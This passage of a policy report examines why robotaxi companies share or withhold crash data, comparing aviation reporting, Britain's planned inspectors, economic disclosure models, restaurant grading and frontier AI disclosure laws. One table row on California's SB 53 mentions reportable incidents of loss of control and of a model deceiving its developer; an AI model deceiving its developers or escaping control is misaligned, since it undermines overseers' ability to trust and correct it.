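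The main barrier to sharing crash data was that the data reveal how a company works. Interviewees thought a rival could use them to infer how the company defines danger, how it builds its machine-learning systems and where those systems fail. One said his team treated a person lying on the ground as a sign that a car might have hit a cyclist or motorcyclist, an idea a rival could copy from the way the company labelled its data. Another said his company's recordings came partly from prototypes it had never announced. Some also worried that the data would raise questions about legal liability. For such reasons, sharing could be politically difficult even within a company.

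The interviewees also saw safety knowledge as a private asset. They agreed that safe roads were a public good, but their companies had spent heavily on finding rare dangerous moments in vast numbers of recordings. One company employed 600 to 700 people to label data. An interviewee called data "the new gold" because the first company to find a solution could be the first to sell it.

The interviewees considered privacy and the cost of handling large files much less important. Companies already blur faces and have ways to reduce the amount of data they send. Several interviewees also thought it wasteful that many companies drive test cars around the same streets in the San Francisco Bay Area to collect much the same recordings.

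These barriers apply more strongly to raw data than to lessons. Waymo could tell Zoox that one of its own cars had dragged a barrier without sharing any sensor recordings. But even a short description has some commercial value. Several interviewees said that identifying a safety problem could take more work than solving it, so a company that describes its failures clearly saves its competitors some of that work.

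Companies may also fail to use the information that others share. None of the interviewees reported using outside data on dangerous events to design their systems. Those who used public datasets mostly did so to train staff, compare algorithms or attract attention to their work. If this is typical, few rivals may use the crash recordings a company publishes. But so little of this data is public that engineers may have had nothing worth using.

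Twelve interviews can show that a reason for secrecy exists, but not how common it is. Even if the twelve people had been chosen at random and had all given the same answer, as many as 22 percent of people in such jobs could plausibly disagree. Sandhaus and colleagues instead recruited through their own professional networks, which they acknowledge may have favored people who were more willing to talk. Three of the twelve had academic affiliations, including one professor. The interviews also reflect Western companies and took place before Waymo opened its data hub and Tesla released its narratives. What people said about sharing may also flatter their employers, since it is easier to tell a researcher that the company's data contain trade secrets than to admit that the data would embarrass it.

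The interviewees suggested federated learning as a way around the problem. Several companies train a shared model, but each keeps its data on its own computers and shares only improvements to the model. This might help every company's software recognize a rare object. It would be less useful for a failure like Cruise's, where the engineers needed to know that their car could do something dangerous after a crash.

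### What companies have shared

Reviews cited by Sandhaus and colleagues found that the datasets companies have shared consist mostly of everyday driving. These data can help engineers train software to recognize cars and pedestrians, but they contain few failures to learn from.

Waymo's 2019 release of about five and a half hours of driving shows why. At an average of 20 mph, its cars would have covered about 110 miles. Waymo's driverless cars later had 7.4 crashes per million miles, including minor bumps, or about one every 135,000 miles. If Waymo had chosen its recordings at random from driving with that crash rate, it would have needed to release more than 1,200 datasets of that size, on average, to include one crash.

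Software trained on few rare cases can perform badly. Sandhaus and colleagues cite research in which object-detection software trained without unusual cases fell to 12.8 percent on a standard measure of how many objects it finds. That research led to CODA, a public dataset of unusual road scenes. Other researchers simulate crashes or reconstruct them from official reports because they can't get the original data.

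Some companies have also published their safety methods, as Zoox did in August 2026. A competitor could adopt Zoox's method, or find a flaw in it and tell the company. But the competitor wouldn't learn from the method which hazards Zoox has discovered in its own cars.

A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, would come closer to doing that. It breaks the overall claim into smaller ones, such as "the car will not move while a person is underneath", and gives evidence for each. If a company published the whole argument, rivals could check its list of hazards for any they had missed. A summary without the evidence would be much less useful, because readers couldn't tell whether the company had tested a claim thoroughly or only asserted it.

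The complete argument is also what a company most wants to protect. Waymo went to court in 2022 to keep information secret, including its procedures for assessing collisions. If those procedures had become public, a less experienced developer could have used them without giving Waymo anything in return.

Recall reports are probably a better source for learning about specific failures than anything companies have shared voluntarily. In its report on the school buses, Waymo explains that its cars drove on because the software calculated that they were blocking another vehicle. Any developer whose cars try not to obstruct buses could test for the same failure. The law required Waymo to write the report, but it is unknown whether other companies used it.

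### How aviation spreads lessons

Bauranov's alternative is aviation, where independent investigators look for the causes of a crash and regulators can make other airlines act on the findings. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, search teams spent two years and an estimated $40 million looking for the fuselage on the ocean floor. Investigators found that ice had made the speed sensors malfunction and that the autopilot had disengaged. The pilots then mistakenly held the plane in a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift.

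Companies not involved in the crash learned from it. Airline pilots around the world had to train for high-altitude stalls. Airbus replaced the speed sensors on all its A330 and A340 planes, and other manufacturers tested theirs in icy conditions. These responses cover most of the six steps, from finding a cause to testing and repairing other aircraft.

The NTSB has investigated more than 153,000 aviation accidents since 1967. It can only recommend changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order them. To do so, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, which describes an unsafe condition and requires operators to correct it by a deadline. Bauranov wants Congress to give NHTSA a similar power over robotaxis. If one company's cars showed a dangerous behavior, NHTSA could require every other company to test for it, fix it and prove that the fix worked.

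The comparison is imperfect because an airworthiness directive normally covers a particular model of aircraft, engine or part, whichever airlines use it, while each robotaxi company writes its own software. An order based on Cruise's crash would therefore have to cover systems that might not share the fault. NHTSA would need to describe the behavior precisely enough for companies to test for it, and some would spend money on testing and find no fault. That may still be worthwhile for a hazard as serious as dragging a pedestrian, but probably not for every minor incident, such as a scraped mirror.

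In July 2026, NHTSA sent self-driving companies a common warning to keep their cars out of the way of emergency crews. A directive like the one Bauranov proposes would also make each company prove that it had done so. The agency may struggle to check that proof because, according to Bauranov, it lost a quarter of its staff in 2025.

Aviation also collects reports of events that nearly caused accidents. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have been able to send confidential accounts to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA regulates these workers, but NASA runs the system, so a pilot who almost lands on the wrong runway can describe the mistake to an agency that has no power over the pilot's license. Regulators, researchers and companies can then study the hazard.

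This part of the system works because it shields people who file reports from publicity and punishment. If newspapers could name them, many pilots would presumably keep quiet about mistakes that nobody else had noticed. NASA's system hides who made a mistake so that others can learn what it was, whereas until May 2026 Tesla's redactions hid what had happened in its robotaxi crashes and left the company's name visible.

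Data on near misses would be especially useful for robotaxis because the worst crashes are rare. Bauranov reports that Waymo had driven 200 million miles by February 2026 with two deaths. Engineers can learn only a little about what kills people from so few cases, and a smaller company may have had none to study.

Copying NASA's system would be difficult, however. A robotaxi has no pilot to volunteer reports, so they would have to come from engineers, safety monitors and remote workers, whose employers control the recordings. With so few companies, it would also be harder to keep reports anonymous. In early 2026, an anonymous report about a remote operator driving a robotaxi into a fence would have pointed fairly clearly to Tesla. Bauranov nevertheless considers the small number of companies an advantage, because a handful can coordinate more easily than hundreds of airlines.

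With so few companies, Waymo's rivals would also gain much more from an exchange than Waymo would. Bauranov estimates that Waymo provides more than 95 percent of American robotaxi rides, so it has had far more chances to discover rare failures. Because Waymo provides most of the rides, what it learns from its own mistakes probably matters more to passengers today than what companies learn from each other, though that will change if Tesla and Zoox keep growing.

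Aviation's safety record doesn't prove that a reporting system like NASA's would have the same effect on roads. According to Bauranov, fatal accidents fell from 10 per 100 million miles in the 1930s to 0.1 in the 1970s. He credits learning across the industry, but engines, navigation and air traffic control also improved greatly. Most of the decline came before NASA's system existed.

### Britain's planned inspectors

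Britain intends to appoint independent investigators for self-driving vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for inspectors whose main purpose is to understand and reduce the risks of harm, and states that it is "no part of that purpose to establish blame or liability". According to *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a December 2025 request for evidence from the Department for Transport, the inspectors would follow the model of Britain's existing air, marine and rail accident investigators. They would publish their findings and recommend changes to companies, government or the police.

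The inspectors could investigate near misses, because the law covers incidents that had the potential to cause damage. They would not need to suspect that the self-driving vehicle was at fault. They could also look for patterns across many incidents, which should help them notice when two companies' cars make the same mistake.

A separate regulator would punish companies, but it could not obtain evidence from the inspectors. The government calls this a "data-sharing firewall". The firewall should make engineers more willing to speak openly, for much the same reason that pilots write to NASA. The regulator could still gather its own evidence, impose fines and suspend a vehicle's authorization. Giving false safety information would be a crime, and senior managers who agreed to it could go to prison.

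The plan lacks aviation's binding directives. The inspectors' recommendations would be advisory, like the NTSB's, which had little effect on NHTSA and Arizona after the Uber crash. The enforcement regulator could order a company to keep its car from repeating a traffic offense. But the sanctions the Department for Transport describes are for a company's own failures, so they would not obviously make a rival test for the same fault.

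The inspectors also don't appear to have started work. The Department for Transport says the government plans to implement the full act from the second half of 2027. SHMA's *UK government’s call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation* (2026) says the government took evidence on the detailed rules until March 5, 2026. GreenFleet's *Call for evidence to shape self-driving vehicle framework* reported that a further consultation would follow in the second half of the year.

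Passenger services may arrive sooner. The part of the act that lets companies apply for passenger permits took effect on May 15, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found that companies were testing in London and hoped to launch services by the end of the year. The committee doubted that safety results from American cities would necessarily hold there. It wanted Transport for London, which must consent to each permit, to require clear plans for sharing data.

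London could therefore have driverless taxis for a year or more before the inspectors begin work. Even then, their powers would cover incidents involving "authorised" automated vehicles, a category that may exclude a trial service with only a passenger permit. In the meantime, the police could investigate a serious crash, but nobody would have the specific job of telling other companies what to test for.

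## Why developers publish or withhold, and what a legal duty changes

What outsiders learn from a crash depends first on what the company chooses to publish or the law makes it publish. Robotaxi companies haven't disclosed information as the best-known economic result on this choice suggests they would, and the reasons affect what a legal duty can achieve. Economists have studied the choice since about 1980, mostly in markets for ordinary goods and services. Their result suggests that no law should be necessary, because customers would punish a company for staying silent.

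### The unraveling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses a box of apples to show why a seller who cannot lie gains nothing by holding back information. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet, and anyone can check the number after the sale. A buyer who hears nothing should assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said so. If the seller promises at least six, the buyer should assume exactly six. Paul Milgrom published a similar argument the same year.

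Economists call this process "unraveling" because, among many firms, it starts with the best and works down. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no firm discloses, buyers expect 0.5, so any firm above 0.5 can earn more by proving its quality. Once those firms disclose, the rest average 0.25, so the firms between 0.25 and 0.5 disclose too. The remaining firms then average 0.125, and so on, until every firm has disclosed except the worst, which has nothing to gain.

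Publishing usually costs something, which stops the process early. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides, Kevin Smith calculates the quality *T* at which a firm would earn the same by publishing or staying silent. If disclosure costs *c*, the firm earns *T* − *c* by publishing. If it stays silent, it earns the average quality of the silent firms, which is *T*/2 when quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The two are equal when *T* = 2*c*, so the lowest fifth of firms stay silent at a cost of 0.1, and all firms do at a cost of 0.5 or more.

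Managers may also withhold facts whose release wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings. One explanation, from Dye's (1985) *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, is that outsiders can't tell whether a manager has the information, so a silent firm with bad news looks the same as a firm with no news.

If a share *p* of firms don't know their own quality, and quality is again spread evenly, the formula in Smith's slides implies that informed firms stay silent when their quality is below √*p*/(1 + √*p*). With *p* at one quarter, the threshold is one third. Half of all firms then stay silent, and half of those are hiding a poor result. Buyers value every silent firm at 0.33, which undervalues the firms that don't know their quality (average 0.5) and overvalues those that are hiding it (average 0.17).

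### Who published mileage

For a long time, Waymo was the only robotaxi company whose published mileage was good enough to calculate a crash rate. Yet every robotaxi company knows its mileage and could publish it at almost no cost. If the simple version of the argument were right, every company but the worst would have done so years ago.

The main cost of publishing may be what others do with the number, as Tesla argued when it claimed that disclosure would harm it commercially. But that cost would have to be very large to keep most firms silent. In the example above, four firms out of five stay silent only if publishing costs 0.4, or 40 percent of what buyers would pay for a perfect product. It is hard to believe that a mileage total would do that much damage to a company with a good record.

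Competition could make firms more willing to publish some figures and less willing to publish others. According to Smith, firms tend to publish good news that would discourage their rivals, such as technical progress, and to withhold good news that would attract them, such as strong demand. By that reasoning, a self-driving car company would tend to publish a low crash rate but withhold detailed ride totals for a profitable neighborhood.

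Dye's version fits better if the hidden fact is the crash rate rather than the mileage. A company that has driven only a few hundred thousand miles doesn't yet know whether its cars are safer than human drivers, so its silence could mean either that its results are bad or that it doesn't have enough data. This could excuse Tesla in the summer of 2025, when its service was new, but not Baidu, whose driverless cars had covered tens of millions of miles.

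Tesla started its weekly reports in October 2026, the same month its weekly mileage in Austin passed Waymo's. We would expect a company to publish its mileage when the figure compares well with a competitor's.

The simplest explanation is that passengers don't assume the worst. Few people waiting for a taxi know which companies publish crash rates, and a company loses nothing by staying silent if customers don't notice. The same thing has happened with simpler products. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, describes a study of salad dressing before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Many makers of high-fat dressings had left the fat content off the label. When the law forced them to print it, the fattiest dressings lost sales, so shoppers evidently hadn't assumed the worst.

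If a robotaxi company doesn't publish its mileage, that doesn't prove its cars are unsafe either. Dranove and Jin report that only about half of American health maintenance organizations, a type of health insurer, voluntarily published quality scores. Those that published were better on average, but some that didn't were better than some that did.

### Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

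If customers don't penalize companies for withholding safety information, a law could require companies to disclose it. The main economic objection is that a company that must disclose whatever it finds may choose not to investigate.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. An example with invented numbers illustrates the objection. A firm's product is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous. The firm would earn $100 million if buyers knew the product was harmless, $4 million if they knew it was dangerous, and $36 million if they assumed its risk was average.

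| | Firm must disclose | Firm may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without a test | $36 million | $25 million |
| Profit after a good result | $100 million | $100 million |
| Profit after a bad result | $4 million | $25 million |
| Average profit after a test | $52 million | $62.5 million |
| Most the firm would pay for the test | $16 million | $37.5 million |

A silent firm earns $25 million when buyers suspect that some silent firms are hiding bad results, assuming 40 percent of firms test. A $20 million test is therefore worth buying only if the firm can hide a bad result. The right to stay silent makes testing more valuable because it protects firms that get bad results and makes buyers suspicious of firms that haven't tested.

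More firms test under the voluntary rule, but buyers never hear about the dangerous products. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for the public, and they found no simple condition that determines which.

Earlier work was less favorable to withholding information. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to investigate, and that sellers should have to disclose. Only buyers might need to be free to withhold information. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* later showed that the case for mandatory disclosure weakens when sellers know more than buyers even before investigating, and that a voluntary rule can then be more efficient. This is relevant to robotaxi companies because they know more than their passengers.

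The objection matters most for hazards that a company has to search for. A robotaxi's sensors record collisions automatically, so a company with a duty to report crashes has little chance to stay ignorant of them. But Zoox found its 62 unnecessary lane crossings only by searching its own records, and a company that feared publicity might not have searched. The problem also affects private cars that don't send crash data to their maker, because the federal rule rewards a carmaker for not knowing about crashes.

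#### Making companies look

A government can require firms to test as well as to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be the better rule if regulators could perfectly control what firms investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. American bicycle makers, for example, must test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether their mattresses resist a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous.

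Even a crude test with somebody crossing mid-block would probably have exposed the flaw in Uber's software before the Tempe crash. Waymo's school bus problem would have been harder to catch because a software update introduced it, so Waymo would have had to repeat the test for each new version. California's reporting rule instead makes companies count hard braking during ordinary driving, which they might not otherwise have done.

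#### When injuries supply the information

*Secrecy and Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) reaches a less favorable conclusion about secrecy because it assumes that a firm learns how safe its product is from customers' injuries, rather than by paying for a study. The firm then decides whether to keep the design or replace it. It may settle with injured customers on condition that they keep quiet, which stops them from helping each other prove their claims.

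The firm replaces a design if its safety, meaning the probability that a customer comes to no harm, is more than *t*/(*N* × *L*) below the average for a new design. Here *t* is the cost of a new design, *N* is the number of customers, and *L* is the cost of an injury, including the expected cost of settling the claim. Suppose a new design costs $10 million, there are a million customers, and *L* is $100. The firm will then keep a design that is up to 0.1 less safe than average. If secret settlements reduce *L* to $80, because fewer people can prove their claims, it will keep a design that is up to 0.125 less safe than average. Secrecy thus keeps some dangerous designs on the market that the firm would otherwise have replaced.

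Secrecy also hurts safe firms in this model. Customers who can't see the injury record are wary of a high price, even when the product is worth it, so the safest products lose sales. A firm might therefore pay an outside auditor to prove that it hides nothing. But the more effectively secret settlements defeat lawsuits, the less a firm is willing to pay for an audit.

The model applies fairly well to crashes, but many of the people a robotaxi might injure, such as pedestrians, are not its customers and can't protect themselves by choosing another taxi company. Daughety and Reinganum find that a firm still replaces dangerous designs too rarely when bystanders bear uncompensated losses.

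Defenders of secret settlements say that secrecy encourages people to settle and prevents frivolous copycat claims. *Illuminating Secrecy*, a later economic analysis, criticizes most of the debate for its shallow treatment of how confidentiality changes the incentive to settle. Neither of the two models of disclosure uses data from a real market, but their disagreement suggests a reason to separate two kinds of duty. A duty to report harm that has already happened carries little risk of discouraging research, and less than a duty to publish everything found in a voluntary search. Confidential near-miss reporting, as in aviation, is one way to treat the two kinds of information differently.

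### Public overreaction and the cost of delay

Companies also fear that the public will overreact to what they disclose. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology on millions of miles of consistent data and not on "a single viral video". That is good advice for estimating a crash rate, but a single video can also reveal a specific problem, as when one led NHTSA to Waymo's school bus violations.

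In a late 2017 survey by AAA, the American motoring club, 63 percent of US drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The figure rose to 73 percent in April 2018, the month after Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, and was still 71 percent in early 2019. A driver had also died in March 2018 in a Tesla using Autopilot, so Uber's crash may account for only part of the rise.

Public fear of self-driving cars did not rise after the Cruise crash of October 2023. AAA found 68 percent of drivers afraid in early 2023 and 66 percent in early 2024. The large increase, from 55 percent to 68, had come the year before the crash. Either most Americans had not heard that the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, or the news only confirmed what they already thought.

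These polls do little to support secrecy. Uber could not have hidden a death on a public road, so opinion would have turned against self-driving cars however little the company disclosed. The fear of overreaction is a better argument for withholding minor incidents, which outsiders might never discover. But withholding can backfire even then, as Tesla found when people judged its robotaxis by the number of crashes alone.

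#### Damage to other companies

One company's crash can hurt its rivals. In an extreme example from Dranove and Jin, a maker of less harmful cigarettes may still say nothing about long-term harm for fear of putting people off smoking altogether. Robotaxi companies could have a similar reason to prefer that no company publish safety information.

The evidence on whether one company's failure hurts its rivals is mixed. After the Cruise crash, other American developers mostly carried on and dismissed Cruise's troubles as the result of expanding too fast, according to Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust*. Motional, for example, opened a factory in Singapore with Hyundai that November. In China, by contrast, the authorities suspended new permits for every company after Baidu's cars stalled in Wuhan. Both cases suggest that the regulator's response matters more to rivals than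 public opinion does. A regulator has more reason to stop every company if it lacks the information to tell them apart and punish the one at fault.

#### Lives lost to delay

Some critics of regulation argue that public fear and the laws it produces cause deaths by keeping safer cars off the road. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer make this case in R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*. They count more than 278,000 US road deaths from 2018 to 2024 and blame part of that toll on opponents of two federal bills that failed after 2017. They describe the people whom self-driving cars might have saved as an "invisible graveyard", and they make the same argument about AI laws.

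The principle is right, because people die when a safer technology is delayed by a year, but the number is misleading. At the human rate in Waymo's cities, even perfect cars would have prevented only about one fatal crash over all the driverless miles Waymo drove through 2024. With a hundred times the mileage, they would have prevented about 110, and the 2017 bills probably could not have produced even that, because the technology was still immature.

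Delaying self-driving cars will do more harm as the fleets grow. If they did one percent of American driving and halved the risk of death, they would save about 200 lives a year, based on the 2024 road death toll. A rule that delayed them by a year would have to prevent a good deal of harm to be justified.

But a duty to publish mileage and crashes need not hold developers back. The 2017 bills would have created a federal framework and overridden some state laws, so their failure is weak evidence about the effect of disclosure. R Street Institute is confident that self-driving cars are "far safer than human drivers", and the best evidence for that comes from the one company that published its mileage for years. Nobody had comparable evidence for driverless cars in 2017, when it might have helped the bills' supporters answer the claim that the public would be crash test dummies.

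#### Whether candor earns trust

Safety advocates reply that the public will trust companies that admit their failures. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Axios that companies should be open about their cars' limitations and how they are addressing them. Edwin Olson, chief executive of the shuttle company May Mobility, agreed that the purpose should be learning, not blame. Fisher reports in EVMagz that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in 2025 that a company that isn't transparent about its fleet has not earned the right to make the road safer. Waymo had the best published record, so it stood to benefit from that standard.

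None of them offered evidence that candor changes public opinion, and AAA's polls contain none. Fear didn't rise after the Cruise affair, as it should have if concealment destroyed trust in the whole industry. Candor has a clearer effect on regulators. It reportedly counted in Waymo's favor with NHTSA in 2025, and Cruise lost its California permits partly because it wasn't candid.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

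Governments have required many other industries to disclose information, and their experience gives a better idea of what a legal duty does. The most famous success is restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera film of dirty kitchens, and two months later the county began issuing each restaurant a letter grade to display in its window. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results at the door.

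Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection scores, hospital admissions and sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. A restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A brought in about 5 percent more than those with a B. The most important finding was that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California, since the higher scores alone might have meant only that inspectors had become more generous.

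Cities within the county made displaying the cards mandatory at different times, and until then restaurants could choose whether to display them. Hygiene improved nearly as much where display was voluntary as where it was mandatory. This is only tentative support for unraveling because, as Jin and Leslie caution, restaurants may have expected display to become mandatory soon.

The 20 percent figure became very influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61 percent of the debates they identified. They had planned to use hospital admissions to measure the effect of a grading system in Seattle, but calculated that even a 20 percent effect would be hard to detect because such admissions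 are rare and erratic. So they re-examined Los Angeles, using 26 years of hospital data instead of five.

The longer record showed that a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California had peaked around 1994. Admissions were already falling when grading began, and they dropped sharply around 1998 in neighboring counties that had changed nothing. The estimated effect of the grades therefore depends on which years and counties are compared.

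| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles with the rest of California (Jin and Leslie, 2003) | Admissions fell 20 percent |
| Southern California counties without new grades, treated as if they had them (Ho and colleagues) | Nearly the same fall |
| Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, after correcting the statistical model (Ho and colleagues) | No effect |
| Los Angeles with central and northern California (Jin and Leslie's 2019 reply) | A pronounced fall |
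| Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California (Jin and Leslie's 2019 reply) | No significant difference |

The neighboring counties are the better comparison because they had the same outbreak, unless the Los Angeles grades also improved kitchens there. So Ho and colleagues have the stronger case about illness. They did not re-examine the inspection scores or revenue, so those findings stand. But without the fall in illness as evidence, we can be less sure how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure laws, cites evidence of grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

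Anyone who studies a disclosure law for robotaxis will face the same statistical problem. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader warned in an earlier version of their reanalysis that a few outbreaks accounted for most of the admissions, so a short study could easily find an effect that wasn't there. Serious robotaxi crashes are even rarer, and one bad software release could cause a cluster of them that skews the results in the same way.

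Other studies suggest that presentation matters. In San Francisco, researchers worked with the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that this cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning cut them by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received one were less likely to earn a second. Dranove and Jin describe a similar result in Massachusetts, where larger drinking water suppliers reduced their violations by 30 to 44 percent after they were required to mail contamination reports to customers. Robotaxi passengers would have to look up the reports now public in a federal data file, so those reports probably put much less pressure on companies.

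### Surgeons' report cards

Disclosure can also make things worse. Between 1990 and 1992, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing heart surgery death rates for each hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but imperfectly, so surgeons could improve their published rates by avoiding the sickest patients.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2 percent die, and 10 very ill ones, of whom 20 percent die. The overall death rate is 3.8 percent. The surgeon can lower it to 2 percent by refusing the very ill patients, without becoming any more skillful. Adjusting the rate perfectly for how ill the patients are would remove this gain, but a partial adjustment would leave some temptation to refuse them.

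David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite tested for this in 2003, using national data on elderly patients insured by Medicare and at risk of needing heart surgery. They compared the two states with report cards to other states, before and after the cards were introduced. According to Dranove and Jin, the study found that the cards led hospitals and surgeons to select their patients. Ho and colleagues summarize its conclusion as a net loss to society. Studies of New York also found that highly ranked hospitals gained little business, so the benefit to patients choosing a hospital was small.

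A robotaxi company could similarly lower its crash rate by refusing rides in heavy rain or through difficult junctions. The passengers it turned away would go with human drivers, who might be more likely to crash. Refusing hard trips is sensible for a new service, but a company whose car could handle them might keep refusing to protect its published crash rate. Mileage broken down by place, weather and time of day would help readers notice this. Readers would still have to agree on how to adjust crash rates for those conditions, and Dranove and Jin note that different adjustments of the same hospital data have produced markedly different rankings.

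Companies can also neglect whatever the law doesn't require them to report. When the US government began publishing some measures of nursing home quality, Dranove and Jin report, homes showed no significant improvement on those measures and got worse on the ones it did not publish. Federal robotaxi reports cover collisions, so a company that wanted a good public record would have more reason to prevent minor collisions than to keep its cars from blocking ambulances. California's new reports on stalled cars should reduce that imbalance if someone outside the company can read them.

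## What frontier AI labs must disclose, and what they publish

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier AI labs to disclose safety information. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has too. The laws are too new for anyone to measure their effect on harm, as economists tried to do with restaurant grades. But California's law has applied since January 2026, and labs have had several serious incidents since then, so we can see what it made them disclose.

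### The laws in California, New York and Europe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators took part. The big labs already published system cards, which report a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and they can put the summary there.

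SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law lets each company decide how to test for this and does not require outside evaluation, so a company could lawfully report that no outsider took part. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting government check what they say about them. The approach is partly meant to gather evidence for later laws.

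New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Lawmakers had replaced much of the original text with language from California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require the same frameworks and transparency reports. New York gives companies less time than California does to report an incident, and it charges large developers fees to fund a new oversight office. The final version dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

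The European Union's *AI Act* (2024) covers smaller models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must assess that risk, reduce it and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission could fine developers from a year later. The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, but the act binds all of them.

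| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Large developers of models that meet California's definition | Developers of models above 10^25 operations |
| Reportable incident | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or stealing a model; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | "Critical safety incidents", with California's definition of catastrophic risk | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law |
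| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What becomes public | Frameworks and model reports; from 2027, a yearly summary of incidents without names | Frameworks and model reports | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of frameworks and model reports where these help to reduce risk |
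| What a company may redact | Trade secrets; details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Broadly as in California | Commercially sensitive details; details that would weaken safeguards |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents | No protection in the act | EU whistleblower directive, since August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

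California's maximum fine of $1 million is small relative to the revenue of the companies it covers. It is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties, and a much smaller share for Google. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an official analysis for the California Legislature. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that New York doesn't let private citizens sue either.

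### Federal law

Congress has not passed a comparable law or overridden the state ones. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every such federal move since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that a president cannot repeal a state law by order, but Congress could override SB 53, and SB 53 itself gives way to federal law where the two conflict.

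A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed to block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The public might have lost California's reports under this plan, but the audits would have tested the labs' statements more thoroughly than SB 53 does.

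The Trump administration has so far preferred to let companies regulate themselves. In October, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that labs were starting to adopt a voluntary safety framework from the president.

### The incident that fell outside SB 53

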